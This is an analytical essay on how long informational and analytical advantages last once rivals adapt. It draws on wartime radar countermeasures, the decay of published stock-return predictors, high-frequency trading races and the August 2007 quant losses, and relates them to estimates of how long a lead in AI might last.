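# How long analytical and informational advantages last once rivals adapt, and what that implies for a lead in AI

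## What a lead is and how its decay is measured

An informational advantage comes from knowing something rivals do not. An analytical advantage comes from drawing better conclusions than they do, often from the same facts. Trading firms, sports teams, navies and intelligence services have all held such advantages, and their rivals have often adapted. How long rivals take to adapt now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), where governments and companies plan on the assumption that they are, or can stay, some months ahead.

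A wartime episode illustrates most parts of a lead and its decay. In September 1942 German submarines began to carry a radio receiver called Metox, which picked up the radar waves that British aircraft used to find them at night, so that crews could dive in time. Metox covered wavelengths from 60 to 265 centimetres, according to OP-20-G's *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreakers, and the British radar worked at about 150. In March 1943 the British started flying a radar that worked at 10 centimetres, which Metox could not receive. The German air force soon recovered one of the new sets from a crashed aircraft, but six months passed before the Germans connected it with their rising submarine losses (McCue, 1990, *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*).

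The question is how fast an advantage like this shrinks once rivals adapt, and whether that helps predict how long a lead in AI would last. RAND, the American policy research institute, describes two positions on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). In the first, rivals invest and imitate, early advantages erode, and only the speed is uncertain. In the second, AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that would make a leader's advantage permanent.

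Policy already relies on guesses about how long a lead lasts. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute (the chips and data centres on which AI runs) and should avoid squandering it. That advice is most useful if the lead can last. The economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also depends on how long a lead lasts, because in it two countries can agree to pause AI development only while each still has time to respond if the other secretly resumes.

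### Lead, gap and value

A *lead* is how much earlier one party reaches a capability than a rival, measured in days, months or years. A *gap* is the difference in performance between two parties on the same date, measured in points or per cent. People often use the words interchangeably, but the two measures can lead to quite different conclusions.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the lead of closed models over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, in both time and capability. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general ability.

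Converting points into months requires an estimate of how fast the frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, are improving. Epoch AI puts that pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, which would make 8 points about seven months. Epoch AI also likens the gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The same 8 points therefore correspond to four, seven or eight and a half months, depending on the method, so a gap in points is a poor substitute for a lead measured directly in months. The estimates probably differ partly because the frontier advances in jumps and several companies take turns advancing it.

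Comparisons of the United States and China have the same problem. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap between the two countries' models as "effectively closed", and Business Today's (2026) report on the index put the top American model's margin at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. Some of the disagreement arises because the two organisations use different tests. But a margin of 2.7 per cent can also be consistent with a lead of several months if scores near the top rise slowly.

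The *value* of an advantage is how much better its holder does with it than without it, measured in a unit that suits the field, such as extra return per month for a trader, extra wins per season for a team, or extra submarines found for an air force. Traders usually call this value *alpha*, the investment return above what the risk taken would explain. *Alpha decay* is the shrinking of alpha as other traders act on the same information.

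A lead can lose its value while it still exists. In 1943 the British were still ahead in radar, but they had fewer surfaced U-boats to find with it because crews were spending more of their passage under water. Conversely, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post presenting the RAND report, points out that rivals may converge in AI capabilities without converging in economic results, so a leader might keep collecting gains after its lead has gone.

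### Three ways for an advantage to end

Rivals can copy the method behind a lead. *Diffusion* is the spread of a method, or of the mere knowledge that it exists, from its first holder to others. Larson's *5 More Mistakes About AI* uses baseball as the example. Billy Beane, general manager of the low-budget Oakland Athletics, used statistics to find good players whom other clubs undervalued. Larson argues that such an edge lasts only while most competitors lack the method. Once they all have it, the method still identifies good players as well as before, but those players are no longer undervalued.

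A rival can also use a *countermeasure*, a device or practice that reduces the value of an advantage without copying it. Metox, for example, let the Germans detect when a British airborne radar was near, so they did not need a better airborne radar of their own.

An advantage can also stop mattering because the environment changes, whatever the rival does. *The Radar Battle of the Bay of Biscay* (Lovell, 1945) is an account of the contest by Bernard Lovell, a physicist at the British radar laboratory. By the time he wrote it, the Allied armies had retaken France and ended that battle. The U-boats had lost the Biscay bases they had used for four years and had to work from Norway and the Baltic. A radar patrol over the bay was then worth very little because the U-boats had moved, not because of anything German engineers had done.

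A lead can end because rivals copy it, because they develop a countermeasure, or because the environment changes. Only copying closes the gap. In the other two cases, the holder may still be years ahead at something that no longer gives an advantage. Counting imitators therefore misses those two endings, and tracking only the holder's gains doesn't show which of the three occurred.

### Four delays in a rival's response

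McCue describes how a device that the enemy could in principle defeat was still useful for a while, because the enemy took time to notice it, argue about what it was and introduce a countermeasure. Distributing the countermeasure to everyone who needs it adds a fourth delay.

*Recognition* is the time until the rival learns that the advantage exists. For the 10-centimetre radar, this time was short if it ended with the first report. On 7 March 1943 a U-boat commander reported a new kind of radar against which Metox was useless, but his superiors took months to settle on that explanation.

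*Understanding* is the time the rival needs to work out what the advantage is. German technical staff spent the summer of 1943 investigating infrared detectors, and then worrying that aircraft were homing in on radiation from Metox, the Germans' own radar warning receiver. OP-20-G dates the correct diagnosis to September.

*Building* is the time it takes to make a working copy or countermeasure. The Germans had a receiver for the new wavelength that autumn, but it broke often and gave very little warning until a better aerial arrived in February 1944.

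*Deployment* is the time it takes to put the answer into wide use. Although Metox was a makeshift device that French industry could produce quickly, some boats still had none at the end of 1942, months after the first sets went to sea.

If the delays follow one another, the holder's lead is roughly their sum, but delays can also be repeated or skipped. After a wrong diagnosis, rivals build the wrong countermeasure and part of the wait starts again. Other countermeasures need no diagnosis. A submarine captain can stay under water without knowing how aircraft are finding him, though doing so made the passage much slower. Countermeasures adopted without understanding the threat typically have drawbacks like this.

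Breaking a rival's response into parts also shows how a leader can slow it. Secrecy can delay recognition and understanding, but once the rival has the idea, the obstacles to building are money, equipment and skilled people. When a finance professor publishes a profitable trading rule, or an AI company releases a model that can do something new, rivals recognize the advance in about the time it takes to read the announcement, so any remaining lead has to come from the other delays.

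The British tried to estimate in advance how long their new radar would be safe from German listening. Lovell recalls that many of the guesses were pessimistic. There was good reason for this, because bombers were carrying closely related equipment over enemy territory and some were certain to crash there.

### The half-life

The *half-life* of an advantage is the time in which it loses half its value. If each month removes the same share of whatever is left, the value after a time t is

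V(t) = V0 × 2^(−t/h)

where V0 is the value at the start and h is the half-life, in the same unit as t. An advantage worth 100 with a half-life of six months is worth 50 after six months, 25 after a year and 12.5 after a year and a half.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of h from two measurements: h = t × ln 2 / ln(V0/V(t)). An advantage that has fallen from 100 to 40 in twelve months has a half-life of about nine months. If V is a rate of gain, such as profit per month, the total gain over the life of the advantage is V0 × h / ln 2. With a half-life of six months, the total is about 8.7 months of profit at the starting rate, and doubling the half-life doubles the total.

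The measured half-life depends on when t begins. Counting from the first use of the advantage covers the whole time the holder had it. Counting from the day rivals learned of it isolates their adaptation, which is what matters here, but that day is often hard to find. In the radar case, either March or September 1943 is defensible, and the two dates would give very different half-lives.

The smooth curve can also be the wrong shape. Copying by many independent traders might well wear a profit down gradually, but a new cipher can end a codebreaker's advantage overnight. If an advantage keeps its full worth of 100 for nine months and then loses everything in a day, its half-life is nine months by the definition. But the formula would give a worth of 54 after eight months, when it was still 100, and 40 after a year, when it was zero. In such cases the half-life is only a rough summary of when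 the value was lost, and the shape of the decline needs to be described separately.

Diffusion in Gan's model does follow the smooth curve. It closes a fixed share of the gap every month, 10.6 per cent in the worked scenario, whose numbers are illustrative, not measured. At that rate, diffusion alone would halve the gap about every six and a half months and never quite close it. But the follower also does its own research, which does not fade as the gap closes, so it eventually catches up.

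Gan calls the time this takes, if the leader stops completely, the *catch-up time*. It is longer than the lead. In the scenario, a leader six months ahead when it stops stays ahead for twelve months, because a follower that has kept pace mostly by borrowing finds less and less left to borrow. The catch-up time, rather than the lead, therefore matters to a government considering a pause.

### Single and renewed leads

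The discussion so far has treated one advantage at a time. A *renewed lead* is one that its holder maintains by making new advances, each of which rivals soon match. For example, a leader might make an advance every three months while a rival matches each one six months after it appears.

| Month | Advances the leader has made | Advances the rival has matched | Leader ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
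| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

If a leader makes an advance every three months and a rival takes six months to match each one, the leader stays ahead even though no advance is exclusive for more than six months. Once the pattern settles, the leader is two advances ahead, which is the matching time divided by the interval between advances. If the rival learns to match in two months, the leader is ahead for two months out of every three and level for the third. If the rival still takes six months but the leader stops advancing after month 12, the rival draws level at month 18.

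Evidence about the half-life of single advantages therefore cannot show on its own how long a leader will stay in front. A leader whose advances each have a short half-life can stay ahead permanently if it keeps making new ones. Likewise, a leader that has been in front for years may have no single advance that lasted more than a few months. Epoch AI's figures for the United States and China look like a lead that keeps being renewed. Every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have never been more than 14 months behind.

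Herbert York, writing about nuclear weapons, used the phrase "the fallacy of the last move" for the belief that some innovation will confer a permanent advantage, as if the opponent would not respond. McCue thinks the phrase encouraged the opposite mistake of rejecting an innovation because someone will eventually counter it. In McCue's view, a sequence of temporary advantages can be as useful as a permanent one, so a short half-life does not prove that an advance was not worth making. This assumes that the next advance is ready in time, which is the hard part.

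### Why codebreaking, trading, sport and radar

In all four fields, the advantage consists largely of knowing or working something out, rivals have strong reasons to respond, and somebody kept dated records. Each field also has evidence that the others lack. In finance, stock prices measure value, and journal publication dates show when a trading signal became public. Professional sports leagues publish results and salaries for every team. Codebreaking archives can show what each side believed about the other's knowledge. Radar has operational records from two navies and a clear sequence of measures and countermeasures.

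Writers on AI already use these comparisons, which is another reason to check them. Defense.info's *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* presents wartime codebreaking as a contest in which harder German ciphers called for more powerful British machines. A 2026 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's press, counts British air defence, where the algorithms mattered as much as the radar, among the precursors of military AI.

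The fit is imperfect because breaking one cipher does not help much in breaking the next generation, at least not automatically, whereas AI systems can help with the research that produces their successors. Gan's model includes this effect, and if it is strong, a lead in AI could grow, unlike a trading signal's profits.

The main worry is that people pick these cases because they already know the stories. Enigma, the Oakland Athletics and the U-boats are famous because the advantage was large and somebody was later free to write about it. The record leaves out edges that trading firms still keep secret, which makes advantages look shorter-lived than they are, but it also leaves out small edges that rivals wiped out within weeks, which makes them look longer-lived. The famous cases alone can't show which omission is larger, so the natural check is a bigger sample of technologies, collected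 without regard to how each one ended.

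## Stock-market signals before and after publication

Finance comes close to providing such a sample. Since the 1970s, academic journals have published hundreds of rules for picking stocks. The sample is biased because journals accept rules that worked in the author's own data, but nobody selected the rules for how long they kept working. Secret strategies and races to trade faster need separate treatment because they have no publication date to count from.

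### Testing a signal

A *return predictor* is a fact about a company, known today, that is associated with higher or lower future returns on its shares. One well-known predictor is company size, since shares in small companies have historically returned more than shares in large ones. Others are based on past prices, such as momentum (shares that have done well recently tend to keep doing well), or on company accounts, such as how fast a firm's assets have grown.

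Researchers test a predictor with a *long-short portfolio*. Every month they rank all stocks by the predictor, buy the fifth with the highest predicted returns and sell short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. If the first group returns 1.2 per cent in a month and the second 0.6 per cent, the portfolio earns the difference of 0.6 per cent, or 60 *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point). When the whole market drops, both groups tend to drop, so the difference mostly reflects the predictor.

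This difference is not quite alpha, because it ignores trading costs and part of it may be compensation for risk. If small companies return more because they are riskier, the extra return should persist after publication, since investors who dislike the risk will still avoid them. If they return more because investors misprice them, readers of the paper can trade on the mispricing, which should shrink it.

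### Three periods in the life of a predictor

McLean and Pontiff (2016, *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*) collected 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies in finance, accounting and economics journals. They rebuilt the portfolio based on each predictor and followed it to 2013 through three periods: the original sample (323 months on average), the gap between the end of that sample and publication (56 months), and the time after publication (156 months).

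Luck can flatter a predictor only in the data where its author found it. If a predictor was a fluke, its return should vanish as soon as those data end, years before the journal prints it. If it was real and traders learned about it from the journal, the return should hold up during the wait and fall afterwards. McLean and Pontiff measured both falls with one regression:

R(i,t) = a(i) + b1 × S(i,t) + b2 × P(i,t) + error

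The average predictor of stock returns earned 58.2 basis points a month in the original sample. Compared with that, its monthly return was an estimated 15.0 basis points (26 per cent) lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 33.7 basis points (58 per cent) lower after publication.

McLean and Pontiff attribute the 32-point difference to trading by people who had learned of the predictor, and they treat it as a minimum estimate of that effect. Some traders see a paper years before a journal publishes it, at seminars or on SSRN, an online archive of working papers. These studies appeared there about a year before journal publication, and trading volume in the affected stocks had already risen during that time. The 26 per cent decline therefore probably reflects some trading by people who learned of the predictor early, as well as luck.

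The split is imprecise because the wait before publication is short and monthly returns are noisy. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, note that the 26 per cent estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, so luck could account for anything from none to almost half of the published return. McLean and Pontiff's estimates also changed as their work progressed, from falls of 10 and 35 per cent in a 2013 draft with 82 predictors.

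### Why 58 per cent is not a half-life

The 58 per cent fall in returns doesn't tell us a signal's half-life, because it is an average over all the months after publication and very different paths give the same average. A return that dropped by 58 per cent on publication day and then never moved would produce it. So would a return that halved every 52 months for thirteen years, ending at an eighth of its starting level. A trader who arrives late would still get 42 per cent of the original return indefinitely in the first case, but almost nothing in the second.

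McLean and Pontiff also split the later months into shorter periods, which shows roughly how the fall progressed. The last column below is approximate because it subtracts each fall from the original 58.2.

| Period | Fall from original sample (basis points a month) | Return left |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months after the data end | about 0 | about 58 |
| Rest of the wait for publication | more than 20 | under 38 |
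| Years 1 and 2 after publication | about the same | under 38 |
| Year 3 | 40.8 | 17.4 |
| Year 4 | 43.3 | 14.9 |
| Year 5 | 20.5 | 37.7 |
| Later years | 33.9 | 24.3 |

For the first two years after publication, returns were no lower than they had been just before. They first fell below half their original level in the third year, rose above half in the fifth, then fell below it again and stayed there. McLean and Pontiff warn that each of these estimates rests on few observations, and the rebound in year five is probably noise.

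Chen and Zimmermann average returns on 207 predictors over the previous three years, which gives a smoother curve. Counting from the end of the original data, returns are about 25 per cent lower after three years, 40 per cent lower after five and 50 per cent lower after ten. A three-year average lags actual returns by about a year and a half, so returns would have halved after about eight and a half years. In McLean and Pontiff's figures, the first two or three years after publication fall about seven or eight years after the data end, so the two studies agree fairly well. Most of the time it takes returns to halve passes before the paper appears in print or soon after.

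The estimated loss also depends on how much of the original return was luck. If luck accounted for the full 26 per cent of the original 58.2 basis points, the true return was about 43 basis points, and the fall to 24.5 after publication is a loss of 43 per cent, which is less than half. If luck accounted for only 12 per cent, the loss is 52 per cent.

Decay also distorts measured returns. When traders discover that a group of shares is too cheap, their buying raises the price, so existing holders earn an unusually good return while the opportunity is disappearing. If shares are 10 per cent too cheap and traders close the discount within a year, that year's return looks excellent, and a researcher who includes it in an average will conclude that the strategy still works well. Penasse (2022), in *Understanding Alpha Decay*, estimates that for the most commonly studied predictors this makes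 measured alpha differ from true alpha by about 1.4 per cent a year. McLean and Pontiff's average predictor earned about 7 per cent a year in its original sample, so the distortion is not small. It might also help explain why returns do not fall at all in the first year after the original sample ends.

### Which predictors lost most

In McLean and Pontiff's data, returns fell more after publication for predictors with higher original returns or stronger statistical support. If a predictor's original return was one standard deviation (about 40 basis points) above average, its return fell by roughly 22 basis points more than the average predictor's.

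Predictors with higher original returns lose more basis points, but about the same proportion of their return. McLean and Pontiff estimated the fall at about 0.2 basis points plus 55 per cent of the original return. A predictor that had earned 100 basis points a month would lose about 55, and one that had earned 30 would lose about 17, so both would keep a little under half. Traders could produce this pattern by putting money into each opportunity roughly in proportion to its size. Luck could produce a similar pattern, because the most impressive results in any batch tend to owe the most to chance.

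Signals built only from prices and trading volume, such as momentum, had the highest returns before publication and the largest fall afterward, about 45 basis points, though the difference from other types was not statistically reliable. Returns fell least, by about 12 basis points, for signals that compare a company's market price with its accounts, such as the ratio of sales to price.

Stocks that are hard to trade kept earning higher returns after publication. Some have wide spreads between buying and selling prices, and others have high *idiosyncratic risk*, meaning that their prices swing for company-specific reasons that a trader cannot easily hedge. McLean and Pontiff ranked all stocks from 0 to 1 on this risk. A portfolio whose stocks ranked 0.1 higher on average earned about 20 basis points a month more, both before and after publication.

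Returns on predictors that relied on risky and illiquid stocks started higher and stayed higher, but they fell by about as much as returns on other predictors, so the common summary that they decayed more slowly overstates the result. Dollar trading volume was the exception, since returns fell significantly more for predictors that relied on heavily traded stocks. The evidence is therefore good that trading costs affect how much of a published advantage survives, but weaker that they slow the loss of the rest.

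### Luck, learning or cheaper trading

Researchers have three main explanations for the fall. The first is data mining: researchers try many rules, some work by chance, and journals publish those. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in 2016 that most findings in financial economics are probably false for this reason. Linnainmaa and Roberts tested 36 accounting-based predictors on data from before and after their original samples, and found alpha about 60 per cent lower in both periods. Traders in the earlier period could not have learned from papers that had not yet been written, so this is a serious objection to the idea that the fall comes from traders learning from published research.

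Chen and Zimmermann answer with the size of the original results. A *t-statistic* is an average return divided by its standard error, and the usual bar for a finding is 2. If a predictor were worthless, a researcher would have to try about 16,000 rules to find one with a t-statistic above 4, and 74 of their 207 predictors exceed 4. They turn this into a correction. If σ is how widely the true returns of researchers' ideas vary, measured in standard errors, then the best estimate of a predictor's true strength is

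corrected t = t × (1 − 1/(1 + σ²))

The data fit a σ of about 3, which implies a correction of about 10 per cent. Three teams using more elaborate methods, one of them Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, estimated corrections of 10 to 15 per cent. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen also rebuilt published predictors from scratch and found most of them statistically significant. Hou, Xue and Zhang reported that 65 per cent of 452 predictors failed to replicate. Chen and Zimmermann reply that the original papers had clearly shown a significant result for only about 26 per cent of those 452, so many of the "failures" had no clearly significant result to replicate.

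The timing of the fall is also evidence against luck. Returns in one month barely predict returns in the next, so a lucky streak should stop within months of the end of the original data, but returns declined for about a decade. Chen and Zimmermann estimate that luck accounts for about 12 points of the 50 per cent fall and real change for about 38. They interpret the weak returns in earlier decades as a sign that predictors depend on market conditions, which seems plausible but is harder to check.

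Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared published predictors with ones found by deliberately mining data. They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using any theory, and matched each published predictor with the ratios that had a t-statistic above 2 in the same original sample. After the original samples ended, the published predictors kept 53 per cent of their return and the mined ones 51 per cent. As a control, they formed portfolios from the letters in stock ticker symbols, which should mean nothing, and those earned about zero after the samples ended. So mining accounts finds real patterns, and journal review adds very little to how long they last.

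That result weakens the learning explanation as well. If unpublished ratios fade as much as published ones, the cause may not be publication but cheaper trading. From the early 2000s, electronic markets and better data also made it easier to exploit every pattern at once. When Chen and colleagues added a marker for the years after 2004 to their regression, it accounted for a fall of about 60 per cent, and the separate fall at the end of each sample disappeared for most predictors. The exception was the 36 predictors originally explained as payment for risk, which did worst, losing about another 23 points, although they should have been the least affected by publicity.

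McLean and Pontiff had tested for the same thing and got a different answer. They compared each predictor with the average of all predictors in the same month, which strips out anything that affects the whole market, such as lower trading costs. Published predictors still returned 31.0 basis points less than before, a fall of 53 per cent. They also looked at what traders did:

- Short sellers moved in. In the original samples, short selling was only slightly heavier among the stocks that a predictor marked as overpriced than among those it favoured. The difference was about three times as large after publication.
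- Published predictors began to move together. Before publication, a predictor's returns rose and fell with those of other unpublished predictors and had no relation to published ones. After publication this reversed, which suggests that the same traders were now holding all the published strategies.

Cheaper trading alone does not explain why a predictor would switch groups at about the time of its publication. But the effects of cheaper trading and of publication are hard to separate in American data. The average predictor in McLean and Pontiff's sample was published in 2000, so most of the period after its publication falls after 2004. The mined ratios are not a clean comparison either, because many of them measure asset growth, share issues or accruals (the part of profit that has not yet arrived as cash), which are also the subjects of famous papers. Traders who read about asset growth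 will push down the return on a mined ratio that tracks it. Ratios that did well between 1963 and 1980 kept their full return on average until 2004, then fell to about 40 per cent of it. The papers on accruals and on investment date from 1996 and 2004, so this timing fits either explanation.

Foreign markets offer a useful comparison because the same papers are available everywhere. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015. In the United States, the average return of 72 basis points fell by 38 per cent after the original sample and by 62 per cent after publication, close to McLean and Pontiff's results. None of the other 38 markets showed a reliable fall. Depending on how they combined the countries, the change after publication ranged from a 19 per cent drop to a 42 per cent rise.

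Most of the predictors came from American data, so foreign returns after the original sample test them in a new place and a new period. Those returns were about two thirds of the original American returns, which is hard to explain by luck. This is also evidence that knowing about a predictor is not enough to remove it, because professional investors in Tokyo or Frankfurt could read the same journals as those in New York, and American funds could in principle trade abroad.

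Jacobs and Müller suspected that the gap arose because foreign stocks were smaller or the predictors weaker abroad, so they narrowed the comparison to larger companies and to predictors that had earned similar returns in both places. Among companies above the median size on the New York Stock Exchange, where trading was easiest, the predictors' returns fell by 76 to 82 per cent in America and 25 to 38 per cent abroad. They attributed the smaller foreign fall to barriers that keep investors from moving money between markets. Of the four delays, recognition and understanding were about equally short everywhere, but deployment took longer abroad.

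Some researchers still attribute the decay to *overfitting*, the tailoring of a rule to quirks in old data. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) measured the fall in the Sharpe ratio (return divided by its volatility) for 72 predictors. The year of publication explained 30 per cent of the differences in decay, with each later year adding about 5 percentage points to a new predictor's decay. Signs of overfitting, such as the number of steps needed to calculate the signal, explained another 15 per cent, and measures of how easily traders could exploit the signal added little. The trend by year could reflect either overfitting or trading, because computing power grew both for researchers, who could use it to search for flukes, and for traders, who could use it to remove real patterns.

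Luck looks like the smallest of the three causes, probably accounting for 10 to 15 points of the fall. Learning and cheaper trading account for the rest, and the foreign evidence suggests that neither has much effect alone, since a trader needs both the idea and a cheap way to act on it.

### What is left after costs

The returns given so far leave out trading costs. A trader who follows a predictor has to buy and sell whenever the ranking changes, and each trade costs about half the *spread*, the difference between the buying and selling prices. *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (Chen and Velikov, 2023) subtracts these costs from the returns of 204 predictors, using the cheapest way to trade each one. In the original samples, the average predictor earned 68 basis points a month before costs and 44 after costs. Its return after costs fell to 9 basis points after publication,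 and to 4 in months that were both after publication and after 2005.

The average signal kept about 40 to 50 per cent of its gross return, but a trader's net profit from it fell by 80 to 90 per cent. The 4 basis points left after costs overstate that profit, since Chen and Velikov left out the fees for borrowing shares, which average 10 to 20 basis points a month, and the effect of a large order on the price. The strongest predictors did hardly better. One at the 90th percentile earned 127 basis points before costs in its original sample, but its expected return after costs in recent data is about 6. Strategies that combined many predictors earned as much as 380 before costs between 1985 and 2005, and the best of them now earns about 20 after costs.

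Investors who expect the decay cannot do much about it either. *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) studies investors who decide how much to put into each predictor using only data from before publication. Allowing for the expected decay when setting those amounts left their alpha after publication about the same.

In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz gave a reason why returns should stop falling somewhere above zero. If information costs something to collect and prices already reflect all of it, nobody can earn back the cost. Everyone then stops collecting it, prices no longer reflect it, and collecting it becomes profitable again. Each informed trader's gain shrinks as more traders become informed, so the market can only settle where that gain just covers the cost. If the cost rises, fewer traders are informed and each gains more.

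This predicts that gross returns will fall to a floor near the cost of trading, leaving net returns close to zero. Because a published predictor costs almost nothing to learn, that floor should come mainly from spreads, borrowing fees and the risk that a position loses money for years before it pays.

The evidence roughly fits the idea that trading costs set a floor under returns. McLean and Pontiff rejected the hypothesis that returns vanish after publication, and in Chen and colleagues' data the decline flattens between five and ten years after the sample ends. In Chen and Velikov's data, gross returns fall from 68 basis points to about 34 after publication. The average trader nets 9, so costs take about 25. After 2005, the gross return is about 19, down 72 per cent from the original, and the net is 4, so costs take about 15. The gross return fell as trading got cheaper, as it should if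 costs set the floor.

A floor changes how to calculate a half-life. The formula V0 × 2^(−t/h) assumes that an advantage eventually disappears. With a floor F it becomes

V(t) = F + (V0 − F) × 2^(−t/h)

where h is now the half-life of only the part that can disappear. Chen and Zimmermann's curve starts at 100, passes 75 after three years and 60 after five, and reaches about 50 after ten. With F at 50, the part that can disappear has a half-life of two to three years from the end of the original data. Taking out 12 points for luck at the start moves the estimate to between two and a half and five years. This is a rough fit to three points on a curve, and the clock starts on average more than four years before the journal appears. The floor is also specific to a market in which acting on an idea costs money every month. A trader with lower costs than everyone else could keep earning from a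 published signal after the others had stopped.

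## Secret and speed-based trading advantages

Some traders profit by acting first on information that everybody has. Others use methods they never publish. Researchers have used exchange records, or simulations of what secretive traders probably did, to measure how these advantages decay.

### The race to trade first

A futures contract that trades in Chicago and SPY, a fund that trades in New York, both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so their prices should always move together. When news moves the futures price, the SPY price lags by a fraction of a second, and a fast trader can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other at almost no risk. In exchange records from 2005 to 2011, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found about 900 moments on an average day when the price difference was large enough to cover the bid-ask spread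 in both markets.

The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, so its duration halved about every 19 months. The median profit per opportunity stayed near 0.08 index points, apart from a rise during the 2008 financial crisis. The whole trade was worth about $75 million a year.

The steady median profit could partly result from the method, because Budish and colleagues dropped any opportunity worth less than 0.05 index points. Opportunities whose profits shrank below that level would have left the sample instead of lowering the median. The number of recorded opportunities would then have fallen too, but it mostly followed how much the market moved each day, which explains 88 per cent of the variation in the daily count. Any hidden decline was therefore probably small.

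Each piece of equipment lost its value quickly. In 2010 the company Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago. It cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. By 2013 microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds, and the cable was obsolete. A trader who needed 50 milliseconds to react could have caught most opportunities in 2005 but almost none in 2011.

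Competition doesn't end the race for speed, because an exchange handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose the futures price jumps while a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell) has an offer to sell SPY at the old price. It sends a message to withdraw the offer, and at the same moment many other firms send orders to buy at that price. The market maker has to beat all of them and usually fails. However fast everyone becomes, one firm is still first, and the same profit is available at the next jump. Budish and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in which all the firms would be better off if none spent money on speed, but each has a reason to spend.

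Market makers cover these losses by quoting wider spreads, which ordinary investors pay. In Budish and colleagues' model, those investors pay for everything the firms spend on speed. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches. With one batch a second, for example, a one-millisecond lead would be worth a thousandth of what it is worth now.

Standard exchange records show only orders that changed something, so they omit traders who tried and lost. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message, including failed ones, that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest 100, had 537 races a day, and these races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume. The winner typically beat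 the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, small random delays inside the exchange's computers allowed a message that arrived slightly later to win.

The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of the wins and 87 per cent of the losses. The data cover only nine weeks, so they can't show whether the same six had led for years. Still, the concentration is consistent with a lead that has to be renewed, since few firms can afford to keep buying the next upgrade.

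### Crowding and the losses of August 2007

Firms in a speed race know what their rivals are trying to do. Hedge funds that trade on statistical patterns usually don't, because they all hide their methods. They also hide them from researchers, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used a stand-in, a simple strategy that academics had published in 1990. Every day a trader buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. The weight of stock i in the portfolio on day t is

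w(i,t) = −(1/N) × (R(i,t−1) − R(m,t−1))

where N is the number of stocks, R(i,t−1) is the stock's return the day before and R(m,t−1) is the average return of all the stocks that day. The trader gains when prices overreact and bounce back. Part of the gain is payment for a service, since the trader is buying when others are in a hurry to sell.

The table shows the strategy's average daily return before trading costs. The last column shows the leverage a fund would have needed to match the 1998 return. Leverage here is the total value of positions, both bought and sold short, per dollar of capital.

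| Year | Average daily return (%) | Leverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38 | – |
| 1998 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44 | 2.6 |
| 2002 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37 | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15 | 7.8 |
| 2007 (to August) | 0.13 | 9.0 |

From 1995 to 2007 the return halved about every three and a half years, though unevenly. It fell by two thirds by 1999, then changed little until 2002. The early figures are far above what anyone could have earned, because trading nearly 4,800 stocks every day would have been extremely expensive in 1995. The decline also appears outside this simulation. *Short Term Reversals and the Efficiency of Liquidity Provision* tests a monthly version, which buys the previous month's losers, and reports that returns fell after 2000 for companies of every size and became statistically insignificant for all but the smallest.

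Copying explains some of the fall, but it is hard to say how much. Hedge funds in the two categories that Khandani and Lo followed held a record of over $160 billion at the start of 2007. Meanwhile, American exchanges had cut their price steps from 12.5 cents to one cent, which reduced what traders earned by supplying shares to people in a hurry. Stock prices had also become less volatile. Either change would have lowered the return even with no new imitators.

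Khandani and Lo believe that managers responded to falling returns by borrowing more to keep delivering the returns investors expected. The leverage in the table is what the simulated strategy required, and actual funds may have used more or less.

In the second week of August 2007 the simulated strategy lost 1.16 per cent on Tuesday, 2.83 on Wednesday and 2.86 on Thursday. With leverage of eight to one, roughly what the 2006 return called for, a fund would have lost a little over a quarter of its capital over the three days. The broader American stock market rose on the first two. On Friday the strategy regained 5.92 per cent, or nearly 24 per cent with leverage, and its loss for the week without leverage was only 0.43 per cent.

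Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgage securities. Such a fund would sell the stocks it owned and buy back the ones it had sold short. This lowers the price of the first group and raises the price of the second, so every other fund with similar positions loses money. Many of those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. Funds that sold on Wednesday and Thursday also missed much of Friday's recovery. The press reported that some of the industry's most consistent performers lost between 5 and 30 per cent that month.

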